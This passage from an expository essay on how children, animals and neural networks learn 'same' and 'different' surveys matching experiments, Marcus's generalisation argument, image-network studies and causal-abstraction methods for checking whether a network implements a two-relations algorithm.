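Practice with the words "same" and "different" helped more. In a third experiment, children taught a puppet to say these words about a series of cards, with corrections, and then did the matching task, in which the experimenter used neither word. Three-year-olds chose the matching pair 69% of the time, while two-year-olds stayed at chance. Three-year-olds who had picked up the words quickly scored 83%, and the slower ones scored 57%. The improvement over the earlier three-year-olds fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the quick learners may have been better at such tasks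 anyway.

In a fourth experiment, the experimenter called the sample a "truffet", a made-up word, and asked which of the other cards was also a truffet. On the first three trials, two-year-olds who heard the word chose the matching pair 73% of the time, compared with 60% for those who heard no label. For four-year-olds the figures were 77% and 59%. Since "truffet" had no meaning for the children, it can't have given them a concept of sameness. Christie and Gentner think that a shared name leads children to compare the cards, and that the comparison helps them notice the relation.

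In all these experiments, unlike in the animal studies, Christie and Gentner kept the task simple by using only samples of identical shapes, so the correct card always showed two identical shapes. A child who just liked matching pairs would have scored 100% without looking at the sample. The untrained two- and three-year-olds evidently had no strong preference for matching pairs, but a few minutes of talk about sameness could have created one.

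Babies respond to sameness long before they could pass Christie and Gentner's test. *Representations of Abstract Relations in Infancy* reviews evidence that newborns' brains respond in a specific way to sequences in which a syllable repeats, and that three-month-olds get used to a series of matching pairs. Children learn to apply the words "same" and "different" to pairs only in their fourth year. So a two-year-old who fails the test can presumably still detect that two squares match, but seems to have trouble using that fact to choose between other pairs.

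### From success to symbols

Premack's abstract code and the "mental symbol for same" both explain a subject's success by saying it has the right kind of symbol. Geiger and colleagues object that this can become circular. If the only evidence for the symbol is that the subject passed, the symbol can't also explain why it passed. And if we attribute symbols to newborns and bees by the same reasoning, symbols can't explain why the crows passed without training on relational trials while one baboon needed 17,900 of them.

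Someone who favours symbols could reply that newborns and bees pass only tests of sameness between individual things, and that symbols are needed for relations between relations. This is close to Premack's view, and it explains the bees' success better than the crows'. Premack could say that crows have the abstract code and need little help using it, but the evidence for the code would again be that they passed. To avoid circular reasoning, he would need evidence for the code other than success on the task it is supposed to explain.

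*Nonhuman and Nonhuman-Human Communication* uses a harder test, based on Premack's strict criteria, which require a subject to work out what is the same about two objects and what is different. When shown two objects and asked aloud what was the same or what was different, the parrot Alex could name the colour, shape or material. Alex used learned labels to communicate, unlike a crow that responds by uncovering a cup. But his answers are still behaviour, and they don't show whether he used labels, or anything else symbol-like, to compare the objects.

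In a 2017 review, Edward Wasserman, who co-authored the crow study, Leyre Castro and Joël Fagot instead treat animals' grasp of sameness as graded. As Geiger and colleagues summarise this view, animals can apply "same" and "different" to objects they have never seen, but how well they do so depends heavily on how varied the training objects were. Learning can take hundreds or tens of thousands of trials, and the result is noisy. This pattern does not look like the use of a symbol that an animal either has or lacks.

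Pigeons also seem to transfer matching to new stimuli better when they are trained with more stimuli. According to *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, pigeons trained to match red and green showed only some evidence of matching when the colours changed to blue and yellow. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* reports that pigeons trained with a large number of colour photographs transferred very well to new ones. This comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments differed in more than the number of stimuli.

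The graded view is better than the symbolic one at explaining why training matters so much. It is weaker as an argument about what happens on a single trial. Suppose that a crow makes an exact same-or-different judgment on a share k of trials and guesses on the rest. It will be correct on

k + (1 − k)/2

of them. A crow that judges exactly on half the trials and guesses on the other half will score 75%, about what these crows scored. A crow that compares two fuzzy impressions of variability every time could score 75% too. Averages can't separate these, and slow learning can't either, because a learner may take thousands of trials to acquire a state that is all-or-none once it exists.

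### What a failure or a pass shows

Failures are especially hard to interpret. Pigeons tend to fear new things, so their accuracy on new stimuli may drop because they are afraid rather than because they lack the concept. In *Chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) relational matching*, three chimpanzees had to find food under the cup whose relative size matched that of a cup in another set. Two seemed to fail at first, but a closer analysis showed that they had consistently followed a different strategy that the experiment didn't reward.

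Children's preferences can also hide an ability. *Relational Reasoning Across Cultures* describes a test in which two different blocks, one of them a blue square, set off music. The child then chooses between two blue squares and a pair of different blocks in new shapes and colours. A child who picks the blue squares has assumed that blue squares cause music, which is a sensible guess and not evidence that the child couldn't see the relation. Unless the experimenter can rule out fear, rival strategies and misunderstanding, a failure shows little more than that the subject didn't use the relation under the conditions of the test.

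A pass is more informative, because rote memory of particular displays can't explain it if the objects are new, and the subject can't have learned the answer from the test trials if every choice earns food. The subject's choices must then depend on something that differs between matching and non-matching pairs, whatever the objects are. Crows' choices do depend on such a difference, but Smirnova and colleagues call it premature to suppose that crows process the relations in the way that people do.

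Even when a baboon passes the test, the experiments don't show which procedure it used. The sample disappears when the baboon touches it, and the two options appear afterwards, so the animal has to remember something about the sample. It might remember the verdict "same", as in the two-relations algorithm. Or it might remember what the two triangles looked like and do all the comparing once the options appear, much as the first-object procedure keeps a copy of w. Either way it touches the two squares. To distinguish these possibilities, psychologists would have to replace the baboon's memory of two triangles with a memory of two circles, or of a triangle and a circle, and watch what it chose. They have no way to do that to a baboon, but researchers can make the equivalent change in an artificial network with a few lines of code.

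## Whether networks can apply equality to objects they have never seen

Searching a network for the two-relations algorithm is pointless if the network has only memorised its training examples. Testing it on new objects would reveal memorisation, and Marcus argued that standard networks would fail this test.

### Marcus's argument

In 1999 Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-old babies two minutes of three-word "sentences" from an artificial language. Some babies heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga na ga" and "li ti li", and others heard ABB. The babies then heard sentences made entirely of new words, and they paid attention longer to those that broke the pattern they were used to. The researchers took this as evidence that babies extract an abstract pattern, and argued that a broad class of recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, could not do the same.

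In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2003) makes the general case with a small puzzle. A learner sees 1010 paired with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110 and 0000 with 0000, and must then decide what goes with 1111. People say 1111. Marcus's network generally produced 1110, which fits the examples equally well because every output in them ends in 0.

Marcus trained another network to swap the 1s and 0s in all sixteen four-digit binary inputs, and then to copy only the inputs that ended in 0. It still could not copy 1111, even though it had seen inputs ending in 1 during the first task.

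Marcus accepted that networks can represent rules. If a single input unit encodes the entire number and connects to a single output unit, the network can only learn functions like f(x) = x or f(x) = 2x, which apply to every number. A network that spreads each number over several units can also copy its input if it has the right weights, and Marcus says that it then implements the rule rather than doing without it. He objected that backpropagation finds those weights only if the training examples demonstrate the rule on every unit.

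### Why some weights learn nothing

The problem is easiest to see when each object has its own input unit, which is 1 when that object is present and 0 otherwise. Hidden unit j adds up its weighted inputs:

zⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ

Write δⱼ for how much the error would change if zⱼ rose slightly, and η for the size of the learning step. Gradient descent then changes each weight by

Δwᵢⱼ = −η δⱼ xᵢ

If input i is 0 in every training example, the weight on that input keeps its random starting value throughout training.

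Now suppose that there are 26 objects, A to Z, and that training uses only A to X. The example of the two unseen letters follows *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021). Let u be the weight from the unit for Y in first position, and let v and v′ be the weights from the units for Y and Z in second position. The hidden unit computes

- bⱼ + u + v for the pair (Y, Y)
- bⱼ + u + v′ for the pair (Y, Z)

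Training has not changed any of these three weights, and v and v′ are drawn from the same random distribution. Over many random starts, the network therefore answers "same" to (Y, Y) as often as to (Y, Z). If it does so with probability r, it gets a fraction r of the matching pairs right and 1 − r of the non-matching pairs, so its average accuracy is 50% for any r. Extra layers can't help, because they receive only the first layer's output.

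This symmetry is the basis of more general results. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) gives a framework for proving that a learning algorithm must fail on rules about identity. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* proves this failure for a broad class of algorithms, including standard deep networks trained with backpropagation, but only for some input encodings.

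In their 2020 paper, Geiger and colleagues challenged the argument over how objects are encoded. They accept that using one unit per object prevents generalisation, and add that using one unit per property also limits it, though less severely. With property units, a network trained on red squares and blue circles can handle a blue square. But if another network has never been trained on a circle, the weights from its circle unit are still random. A single unit for height is less prone to this problem because every object has some height, so the unit is always active.

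### Objects as lists of random numbers

In these experiments, each object was instead a list of random numbers. Every position in the list was active for every object, so training adjusted every weight. No object in the test had appeared in training.

The group also tried pretrained vectors that reflected the objects' properties. They gave each object a set of arbitrary yes-or-no properties, comparable to "is blue" or "has four sides", and trained a small network to predict them, using backpropagation to adjust the objects' vectors as well as the weights. The equality networks then received these vectors, which carried information about each object's properties but not about which pairs match.

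| Task | Network | Training examples needed | Effect of pretrained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic equality | One hidden layer | Over 1,000 for near-perfect accuracy | Faster, most of all with ten properties |
| Sequential (ABA) | Recurrent | Tens of thousands, counting repeats | No clear benefit |
| Hierarchical equality | One hidden layer | Nearly 100,000 | Not a main comparison |
| Hierarchical equality | Two hidden layers | Over 20,000 for its best accuracy | Cut to somewhat over 10,000 |

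The network performed better than chance on basic equality almost immediately. Each training pair appeared only once, so the network could not benefit from repetition.

A standard language model picks its next item from a fixed list and will never pick one that was not in training, so the sequential task needed a different design. The group used an LSTM, a recurrent network that learns what to keep and what to forget at each step, and had it produce a vector. The researchers counted the item nearest to that vector, in either the training or the test vocabulary, as the network's choice. The network became nearly perfect on its training sequences long before it could do the task with new items, so early success on the training set was little evidence that it had learned the pattern.

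These results come from the best settings found in a wide search, averaged over 20 runs. They refute the claim that such networks cannot learn equality, but they don't show that a network with arbitrary settings will learn it. The networks also learn slowly, from tens of thousands of examples, while people in experiments on sequences typically get dozens to hundreds.

The basic network's scores change continuously with its inputs, which also limits what it can learn. If "same" scores higher than "different" for the pair (x, x), it must also score higher for (x, x + ε) when ε is small enough, although those two objects are different. So the network always accepts some near-misses, unless a tie counts as "same", as in the hand-set example. Geiger and colleagues prove this and show that suitable weights can make the band of near-misses arbitrarily narrow. Random test objects are almost never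 near-identical, so a high test score is little guide to how wide the band is.

### Reusing one equality network three times

People seem to learn the hierarchical task faster partly because they already know what "same" means. To imitate this, the group trained a network on basic equality alone and then used it three times over:

h₁ = ReLU([w; x]W + b)

h₂ = ReLU([y; z]W + b)

h₃ = ReLU([h₁; h₂]W + b)

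Here [w; x] is the two objects' lists placed end to end. All three lines use the same weights W and constants b. The third line treats the two earlier results as a pair of objects, and the equality network's output weights turn h₃ into an answer.

This arrangement scored above chance with no training on the hierarchical task. It was nearly perfect within 2,000 hierarchical examples, while the ordinary two-layer network needed 20,000 or more.

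At first the network did well when exactly one pair matched and badly when the right answer was "true", probably because h₁ and h₂ are hidden layers, not truth values. In the hand-set equality network, for example, the hidden layer holds the sizes of the differences between two objects. Two non-matching pairs usually differ by different amounts, so h₁ and h₂ would be unequal and a third comparison would output "false". The same would happen with two matching pairs if their hidden layers also kept information about the particular objects. Further training soon removed most of the errors, but cases with two non-matching pairs remained the hardest.

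The design builds in much of the two-step structure. The network cannot compare w with y until it has compared each with its own partner, and the earlier training on equality supplies the operation for all three comparisons. Geiger and colleagues concede in a footnote that they presupposed the task's hierarchy instead of having the network learn it. The network's success is therefore not evidence that training discovers the two-relations algorithm.

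It shows that a learned comparison can be of some use on inputs that are the results of earlier comparisons rather than objects. This is closer to the reusable "same" that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind than a network with separate weights for each comparison is.

The paper compares the procedure to the experience of Thompson's chimpanzees, which had prior training before they matched relations. But the researchers joined the three copies by hand, whereas a chimpanzee has to work out for itself that its earlier training applies. The network with two hidden layers is a better test of what a network can learn through training, because the researchers did not specify which objects it should compare first.

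### Same and different in images

All these test objects were new, but they were random vectors drawn in the same way as the training vectors. Marcus had distinguished new inputs inside the region that training covers from new inputs outside it, and these vectors fall inside. A network could handle them perfectly and still fail on an unfamiliar kind of object. Images are a natural way to test for such failures.

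Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, trained nine convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect patterns wherever they occur. The networks had two to six convolutional layers and were trained on 23 yes-or-no problems about line drawings, with a million images for each problem. They learned many of the problems about position, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. They did worse on problems about sameness and were close to guessing on some. According to Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, people needed about six examples, on average, to learn the problem that was hardest for the networks, in which one shape is a mirror image of the other.

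Drawings for different problems also look different, so the team built a fairer comparison. Each image showed two small blocks of random black and white squares on a blank background. One group of networks judged whether the blocks were side by side or one above the other, and another whether they were the same. The first task was easy at every setting, but networks increasingly failed to learn the second as the background grew. With images more than 60 pixels wide, over half of the training runs never rose above chance, even with 20 million images.

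Making the blocks larger did not cause the same trouble, though a block of 7 × 7 squares has far more possible patterns than one of 3 × 3. This is hard to explain if the networks were memorising blocks. Kim and colleagues think the networks learned "subtraction templates", filters with a positive region and a negative region, so that identical blocks in those regions cancel out. Each template works for any pattern but only for one arrangement of the two blocks, and a larger background allows many more arrangements. If this is right, the networks could compare blocks they had never seen, but only in arrangements for which they had learned a template.

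The difficulty disappeared when the researchers put each block in its own image and gave each image to its own copy of the convolutional layers. The equality networks of Geiger and colleagues also receive objects that are already separated, since each object always occupies its own input positions. Much of the difficulty with images may therefore come from picking out the two objects rather than comparing them.

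Separation doesn't explain every failure. Kim and colleagues also tested a relation network, which is designed for relational questions, on pairs of coloured shapes. They trained each network on all but one of the 12 combinations of colour and shape. On average, the networks failed to judge sameness for the missing combination. For example, a network that had seen cyan circles and green squares could still fail on cyan squares.

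Other researchers cited results like these (as *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes) to support the overly broad claim that feed-forward networks cannot learn same-different relations. Puebla and Bowers (2021), in *Can Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Same-Different Relations?*, report that another group had since solved the drawing problems with ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. But they object that the test images came from the same generator as the training images.

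A ResNet-50 network that had already learned to classify photographs was trained on 28,000 of the original drawings, then tested on nine new kinds of image that followed the same rule. The score is the probability that the network rates a random "same" image above a random "different" one, so 0.5 is chance. The network scored above 0.9 on new drawings of the original kind and above 0.8 on polygons and open outlines, but 0.7 or less on outlines in random colours, arrows, and objects made of two separate lines.

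The team trained the networks on all but one kind of image and tested them on the remaining kind. This training helped least when the test images looked most unusual. The team then added a second task, judging which object was further to the right, and included the held-out kind of image only in that task's training data. With this addition, performance was excellent on every kind of image except the lines and the arrows.

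Puebla and Bowers conclude that the networks relied on similarity between pixels and had not learned the concept of sameness. The results with random colours support this conclusion, because changing the colours does not change the relation between the shapes. The results with lines are weaker evidence, because a network might fail by not grouping the lines as intended. Each "object" consists of two unconnected lines, and two objects differ only in the gap between their lines.

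### What later image networks achieve

Later networks have overcome much of this, some of them with no change to the architecture. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, took the small convolutional networks that Kim's team had used and trained them on ten kinds of image. With ordinary training, most results were at chance. The researchers then used the same images for meta-learning, which searches for starting weights θ that are good to learn from:

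φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)

minimise Σₜ Lₜ(φₜ)

Lₜ is the error on image type t. The first line is one learning step on that type, and the second scores the starting weights θ by the error that remains after the step. Starting weights that suit only polygons score badly because they also have to be a good basis for arrows and coloured shapes.

After meta-learning, a network with six convolutional layers scored about 95% or more on most kinds of image left out of its training. Lines, arrows and scrambled shapes were still harder, though the network beat the much larger ResNets on all three. The comparison is probably slightly uneven, because each round of meta-learning begins with four to ten labelled examples, so the network seems to have had a little practice with the held-out kind of image that the ResNets did not have.

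Training on many varied images can have a similar effect. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) used a vision transformer, a network that can compare any two patches of an image from its first layer onwards. It had already learned to match 400 million images with their captions, through a method called CLIP. The researchers then trained it on 6,400 images of squiggles and tested it on other kinds of object.

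| Further training on | New squiggles | Handwritten characters | Textured shapes | Photographs of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Photographs of objects | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

The squiggle-trained network also scored 80 to 90% on realistic scenes of three-dimensional objects, where two copies of one object could differ in angle and lighting. These figures are medians over five runs, and one run in five generalised much worse. Networks that started from random weights and trained only on squiggles stayed at chance even on new squiggles. Earlier training on photographs with category labels also helped, though less than earlier training on captioned images.

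The second row shows that high scores can be misleading. The photograph-trained network was perfect on new photographs but scored at chance on squiggles, so it had not learned to compare shapes. Tartaglini and colleagues tested this directly with pairs that shared colour and texture but not shape. A network trained on coloured shapes called 89% of these pairs "same", compared with 2% after training on shapes with the colour and texture masked out.

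These networks perform the basic task of judging a single pair. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) studies relations between relations, using relational match-to-sample with more recent models that handle both images and text. It describes such models as still failing systematically on abstract reasoning.

### Letting only comparisons through

Another way to get generalisation is to give a network's later stages the relations between objects but no information about the objects themselves. In *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) describe a family of networks with this restriction, which they call the relational bottleneck.

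In the simplest version, an encoder φ turns each object into a list of numbers, and the network computes an inner product for every pair of objects:

r(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩ = Σₖ φₖ(x) φₖ(y)

If all the lists have geometric length 1, the inner product is 1 for identical lists and smaller for any others. The next stage receives only the table of these products. The patterns "dog, cat, dog" and "plane, car, plane" produce much the same table, so whatever the network learns from one carries over to the other.

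This kind of built-in comparison would solve even Marcus's problem. If each object has its own unit, the inner product of Y's vector with itself is 1 and with Z's vector is 0, so the comparison works without any training on either letter.

The review reports a test in which a network called ESBN learned rules about identity from 5 of 100 objects. ESBN keeps its record of the objects separate from the part that learns the rule, and the two communicate only through comparisons. It generalised well to the other 95 objects. None of the comparison networks did, although most could do the task when trained on all 100. Similar networks without ESBN's restriction on communication needed about ten times as much training data for relational tasks.

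These results are good evidence that the bottleneck helps networks learn quickly from few objects, but they show much less about what an ordinary network does. In the hierarchical task, a stage that receives only comparisons cannot hold a copy of w, so the design rules out the first-object procedure before training starts. It also gives the network w = x and y = z almost directly, among the six possible comparisons between four objects, so the researchers have supplied the intermediate step, as they did with the reused equality network.

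### How training decides what a network compares

A standard network can develop a comparison of its own, but whether it does depends on how it is trained. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, analyse the basic task in a network with one hidden layer. They start with a solution that needs only four hidden units. Let s be the sum of the first object's numbers and t the sum of the second's. The network's score is

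f = |s + t| − ρ|s − t|

and a positive score means "same". For identical objects, s = t, so the second term vanishes and the score is 2|s|, which is positive. For different random objects, the score is negative with probability (2/π) arctan ρ. That is 50% when ρ is 1, about 94% when it is 10, and over 99% when it is 100.

The units that compute |s + t| give both objects the same weights, and those that compute |s − t| give them opposite weights. Tong and Pehlevan look for these two patterns in trained networks as signs that the networks represent sameness and difference abstractly.

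Whether the patterns appear depends on "learning richness", the amount by which training changes the hidden layer. The researchers control it by dividing the network's output by a number γ. When γ is tiny, small changes to the weights are enough to produce the right answers, so the hidden layer stays close to its random starting state (they call this lazy training). When γ is 1, the weights have to change a lot, and the hidden layer adapts to the task.

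With rich training, the two patterns emerged. The estimated accuracy on new objects after training with L different objects is

½ + ½Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Five training objects are enough for about 97%, however many numbers describe each object. Simulations agreed closely with this estimate, which rests on an approximation. The formal proof that the best weights have the two patterns covers a simplified network with squares in place of ReLU and unlimited training data.

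Lazy training can also produce a network that handles new objects, but the network may need to train on far more objects. The error shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of exp(−L/d²), where L is the number of training objects and d is the number of values that describe each object. In the worst case, doubling d means the network needs four times as many training objects to reach the same error. A lazy network has no units tuned to sameness and relies on statistical differences between matching and non-matching pairs. For example, if s and t are the two objects in a pair, s + t has twice the variance across matching pairs that it has across non-matching pairs.

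The theory held up fairly well on images. Richly trained networks of this simple type solved a version of Kim's block task perfectly at every image size tested, although the blocks sat on a fixed grid, which allows fewer arrangements than the original. On photographs, however, where "same" meant belonging to the same category, the richest training gave the worst results, perhaps because the network fitted its training images too closely.

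Tong and Pehlevan suggest that pigeons, which need long training and are easily distracted by irrelevant details, may be comparable to lazy networks, and humans to rich ones. They acknowledge that nobody knows quite how to measure richness in a living brain. The difference is clear in artificial networks, but accuracy alone can hide it, because with enough training objects both kinds can score highly on new pairs while their hidden layers work differently.

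### What success on new objects leaves open

A network that correctly judges pairs it has never seen is not relying on a memorized list of pairs. If it also succeeds on new kinds of object, as the transformer trained on squiggles did, it is probably not relying on a feature specific to its training images, such as colour. These findings counter Marcus's claim that standard networks need built-in operations over variables.

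They do not reveal the procedure, and the hierarchical networks of Geiger and colleagues provide a neat illustration. The network with one hidden layer solved the task too, after nearly 100,000 examples. Suppose that it kept the two relations apart, with some hidden units responding only to w and x and the rest only to y and z. The output is a weighted sum of hidden units, so the margin by which "true" beats "false" would have the form

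F(w, x) + G(y, z)

Take one matching and one non-matching pair for each position, and write F₌ and F≠, G₌ and G≠ for their contributions. The correct answers require

- F₌ + G₌ > 0 and F≠ + G≠ > 0, because both relations agree
- F₌ + G≠ < 0 and F≠ + G₌ < 0, because they disagree

The two sums in the first line add up to a positive number, and the two in the second line add up to a negative number. This is impossible because both totals contain the same four terms.

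Some hidden units must therefore mix objects from both pairs, for instance by adding the difference between w and x to the difference between y and z. The network gets new objects right even though it has no stage at which one group of units represents whether w equals x, another represents whether y equals z, and a later step compares the two.

A second hidden layer allows for that later step. The two-layer network learned with about a fifth as many examples, as expected if it computed the two relations first, but extra layers can speed up learning for other reasons. Its accuracy on new objects would be the same whether or not it computed the relations first.

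## Implementation defined as matching cause and effect

Changing a network's activations partway through a run can reveal more about the network than its accuracy does. If part of a hidden layer holds the result of comparing w with x, overwriting that part should change the network's answer in the same cases where overwriting the comparison result would change the algorithm's answer. To turn this idea into a definition, researchers describe both the network and the algorithm as causal models.

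### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable has a range of possible values, and each mechanism is a rule that computes one variable's value from the values of others. The two-relations algorithm can be written as a causal model with seven variables. W, X, Y and Z hold the four objects. R₁ is true if W and X match, R₂ is true if Y and Z match, and the answer is true if R₁ and R₂ have the same value.

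A feed-forward network is also a causal model. Every number in every layer is a variable, which researchers call a neuron, and the weighted sums and ReLU functions are the mechanisms. Running either model means setting the inputs and then computing the other variables in order.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) defines an intervention as replacing a variable's mechanism with a fixed value while leaving every other mechanism unchanged. For example, setting R₂ to true cuts its link to Y and Z, so the answer depends only on whether W and X match.

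An interchange intervention fixes a variable to the value it has in another run of the same model. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes the result as the model's output for one input, the base, with some variables set to the values they would have for another input, the source. Geiger's tutorial gives an example for the algorithm, with (B, B, C, D) as the base and (A, B, C, C) as the source. For the base, R₁ is true, R₂ is false and the answer is false. For the source, R₁ is false. Setting R₁ to false in the base run makes both relations false, so the answer changes to true.

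In the algorithm, this operation is an indirect way of writing "false" into R₁. It is far more useful in a network, because nobody knows in advance which numbers play the role of "false". If any do, they should appear in a run on an input whose first pair doesn't match. Researchers also call this operation activation patching.

### Two routes to the same state

To compare a network with an algorithm, a researcher sorts the network's neurons into groups that do not overlap. Each variable of the algorithm gets one group, and the researcher ignores any neurons left over. For each group, a map π turns the group's numbers into a value of the corresponding variable, such as "true" or "false" for R₁. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if

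τ(Run(N, i)) = Run(M, ω(i))

for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm. The symbols have these meanings:

- N is the network and M is the algorithm.
- i is an intervention that sets whole groups of neurons to fixed values. Supplying an input counts as an intervention, because it sets the input neurons.
- Run(N, i) is the value of every neuron after the network has run with i in force.
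- τ applies all the maps π at once, turning a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm.
- ω turns i into its counterpart, which sets the corresponding variables of M to the translated values.
- Run(M, ω(i)) is the value of every variable after the algorithm has run with that counterpart in force.

On the left, someone intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, they translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Both routes must end in the same state.

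Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues derive the maps for the hidden groups from the grouping and from the way people already read the network's inputs and outputs, so researchers cannot choose these maps freely. They assign the numbers that a group has on an input the value that the algorithm's variable has on the same input. If the same numbers occur on two inputs for which the variable has different values, no map exists and the alignment fails. Numbers that never occur on any input get no value, so interventions that use them do not count.

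### A network small enough to check by hand

In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues build a network for which the condition holds exactly. It is a smaller relative of the hand-set network in the tutorial. Each object is a single number, 0 or 1, and the network has thirteen neurons: four inputs, two hidden layers of four, and one output. The first hidden layer holds the differences within each pair:

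h₁ = max(0, w − x), h₂ = max(0, x − w)

h₃ = max(0, y − z), h₄ = max(0, z − y)

At most one of h₁ and h₂ is above zero, so their sum p is the size of the difference between w and x. In the same way, q = h₃ + h₄ is the size of the difference between y and z. The second hidden layer compares the two sizes and also passes them on:

k₁ = max(0, p − q), k₂ = max(0, q − p), k₃ = p, k₄ = q

The output is a weighted sum of these four numbers:

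o = k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄ = |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)

The answer is "true" if o is zero or less and "false" if it is positive. (The paper also applies ReLU to the output, which turns negative results into zero and leaves the answers the same.)

| Input (w, x, y, z) | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | o | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | true |
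| (1, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | false |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | false |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −1.98 | true |

The paper prints the last two output weights as +0.99, but they have to be negative. With +0.99, the last row would give 1.98, and the network would wrongly output "false" for two non-matching pairs. Geiger and colleagues' formula for a larger version of the network has the minus signs.

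The alignment between the network and the algorithm pairs R₁ with the neurons h₁ and h₂, and R₂ with h₃ and h₄. The map for each relation gives "true" if its two neurons are equal, which in practice means both are zero. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

With (1, 1, 0, 1) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source, swapping in the source's result for the first pair changes R₁ in the algorithm from true to false. R₂ is already false, so the answer changes from false to true. In the network, h₁ and h₂ are (0, 0) in the base run and (1, 0) in the source run. Putting the source values into the base run gives a first hidden layer of (1, 0, 0, 1). The later layers then produce −1.98, and the network's answer also changes from false to true.

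The swap must also leave the network's answer unchanged whenever the algorithm's answer would stay the same. With (0, 0, 0, 0) as the source, both first pairs match, so R₁ is true and h₁ and h₂ are zero in both runs, and the swap changes nothing. The same two neurons can't be read as the first-object procedure's copy of w. They are (0, 0) for both the pair (1, 1) and the pair (0, 0), so no map can recover from them whether w was 1 or 0.

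This network also shows why the match between network and algorithm has to leave out unreachable states. If h₁ and h₂ were both forced to 5, a map that only checked whether they were equal would give "true", but the later layers would compute p = 10, which indicates a very different pair. No input produces this state, because one of the two neurons is always zero. The match covers only the states that the network's inputs can produce and combinations of those states.

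Geiger and colleagues check their larger version by computer. Each input consists of four shapes, each of which can be one of three kinds, so there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. Each shape is encoded as two numbers. Pairing every base input with every source input gives 6,561 swaps for each relation alone. Replacing both relations, each from its own source, gives 531,441 combinations. The network and the algorithm agree in every case.

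They also show that three steps turn the network into the algorithm. The first drops the neurons that have no counterpart in the algorithm, so that the output depends directly on the first hidden layer. The second treats each remaining group of neurons as a single variable. The third merges values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "false". This discards information about which object was larger, which never affects the answer. They compare merging values to a philosopher's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecks at a crimson target because it is crimson, since the bird would also have pecked at a scarlet one.

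### When the neurons are the wrong parts

The hand-set network has separate neurons for each relation because a person designed it that way, whereas training usually spreads each piece of information over many shared neurons, as Smolensky held. Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the problem in their alignment study with a network for Boolean AND, which should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its hidden layer has two neurons that hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

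h₁ = cos 20° · x₁ − sin 20° · x₂ ≈ 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = sin 20° · x₁ + cos 20° · x₂ ≈ 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and the network answers "true" if this is positive.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

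The candidate algorithm copies the first input into a variable V₁ and the second into V₂, then checks whether both are true. If the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1), replacing V₁ in the base run with its value from the source run makes both variables true, so the algorithm answers "true".

The obvious alignment pairs V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂. Swapping h₁ replaces −0.34 with 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network wrongly answers "false". Under this alignment, the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network, even though the network gives the correct answer on all four inputs.

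The swap fails because each neuron depends on both inputs. Rotating the altered layer back by 20 degrees gives about (0.88, 0.68). The first input has risen from 0 to only 0.88 instead of 1, and the second has fallen to 0.68 when it should have stayed at 1.

The remedy is to undo the rotation before making the swap. Define two new coordinates:

u₁ = cos 20° · h₁ + sin 20° · h₂

u₂ = −sin 20° · h₁ + cos 20° · h₂

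In the base run (u₁, u₂) is (0, 1), and in the source run it is (1, 1). Replacing only the base run's u₁ with the source run's value gives (1, 1). Rotating back gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28 and an output of 0.08, and the network correctly answers "true". Geiger and colleagues call this operation (rotate, swap, rotate back) a distributed interchange intervention.

The rotation is an example of an alignment map. It is reversible, so it neither adds nor removes information, and by itself it doesn't change what the network does. But it determines which parts of the hidden layer a researcher can swap independently. Someone who swapped only neurons would wrongly conclude that this network does not implement the algorithm, because they had divided the hidden layer the wrong way. So a failed search is evidence only against the alignments tried, and the network may still implement the algorithm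 under another.

A successful search in this example shows little, because V₁ and V₂ are just copies of the inputs. The equality task is more demanding because its two truth values don't appear anywhere in the input.

### Measuring an approximate match

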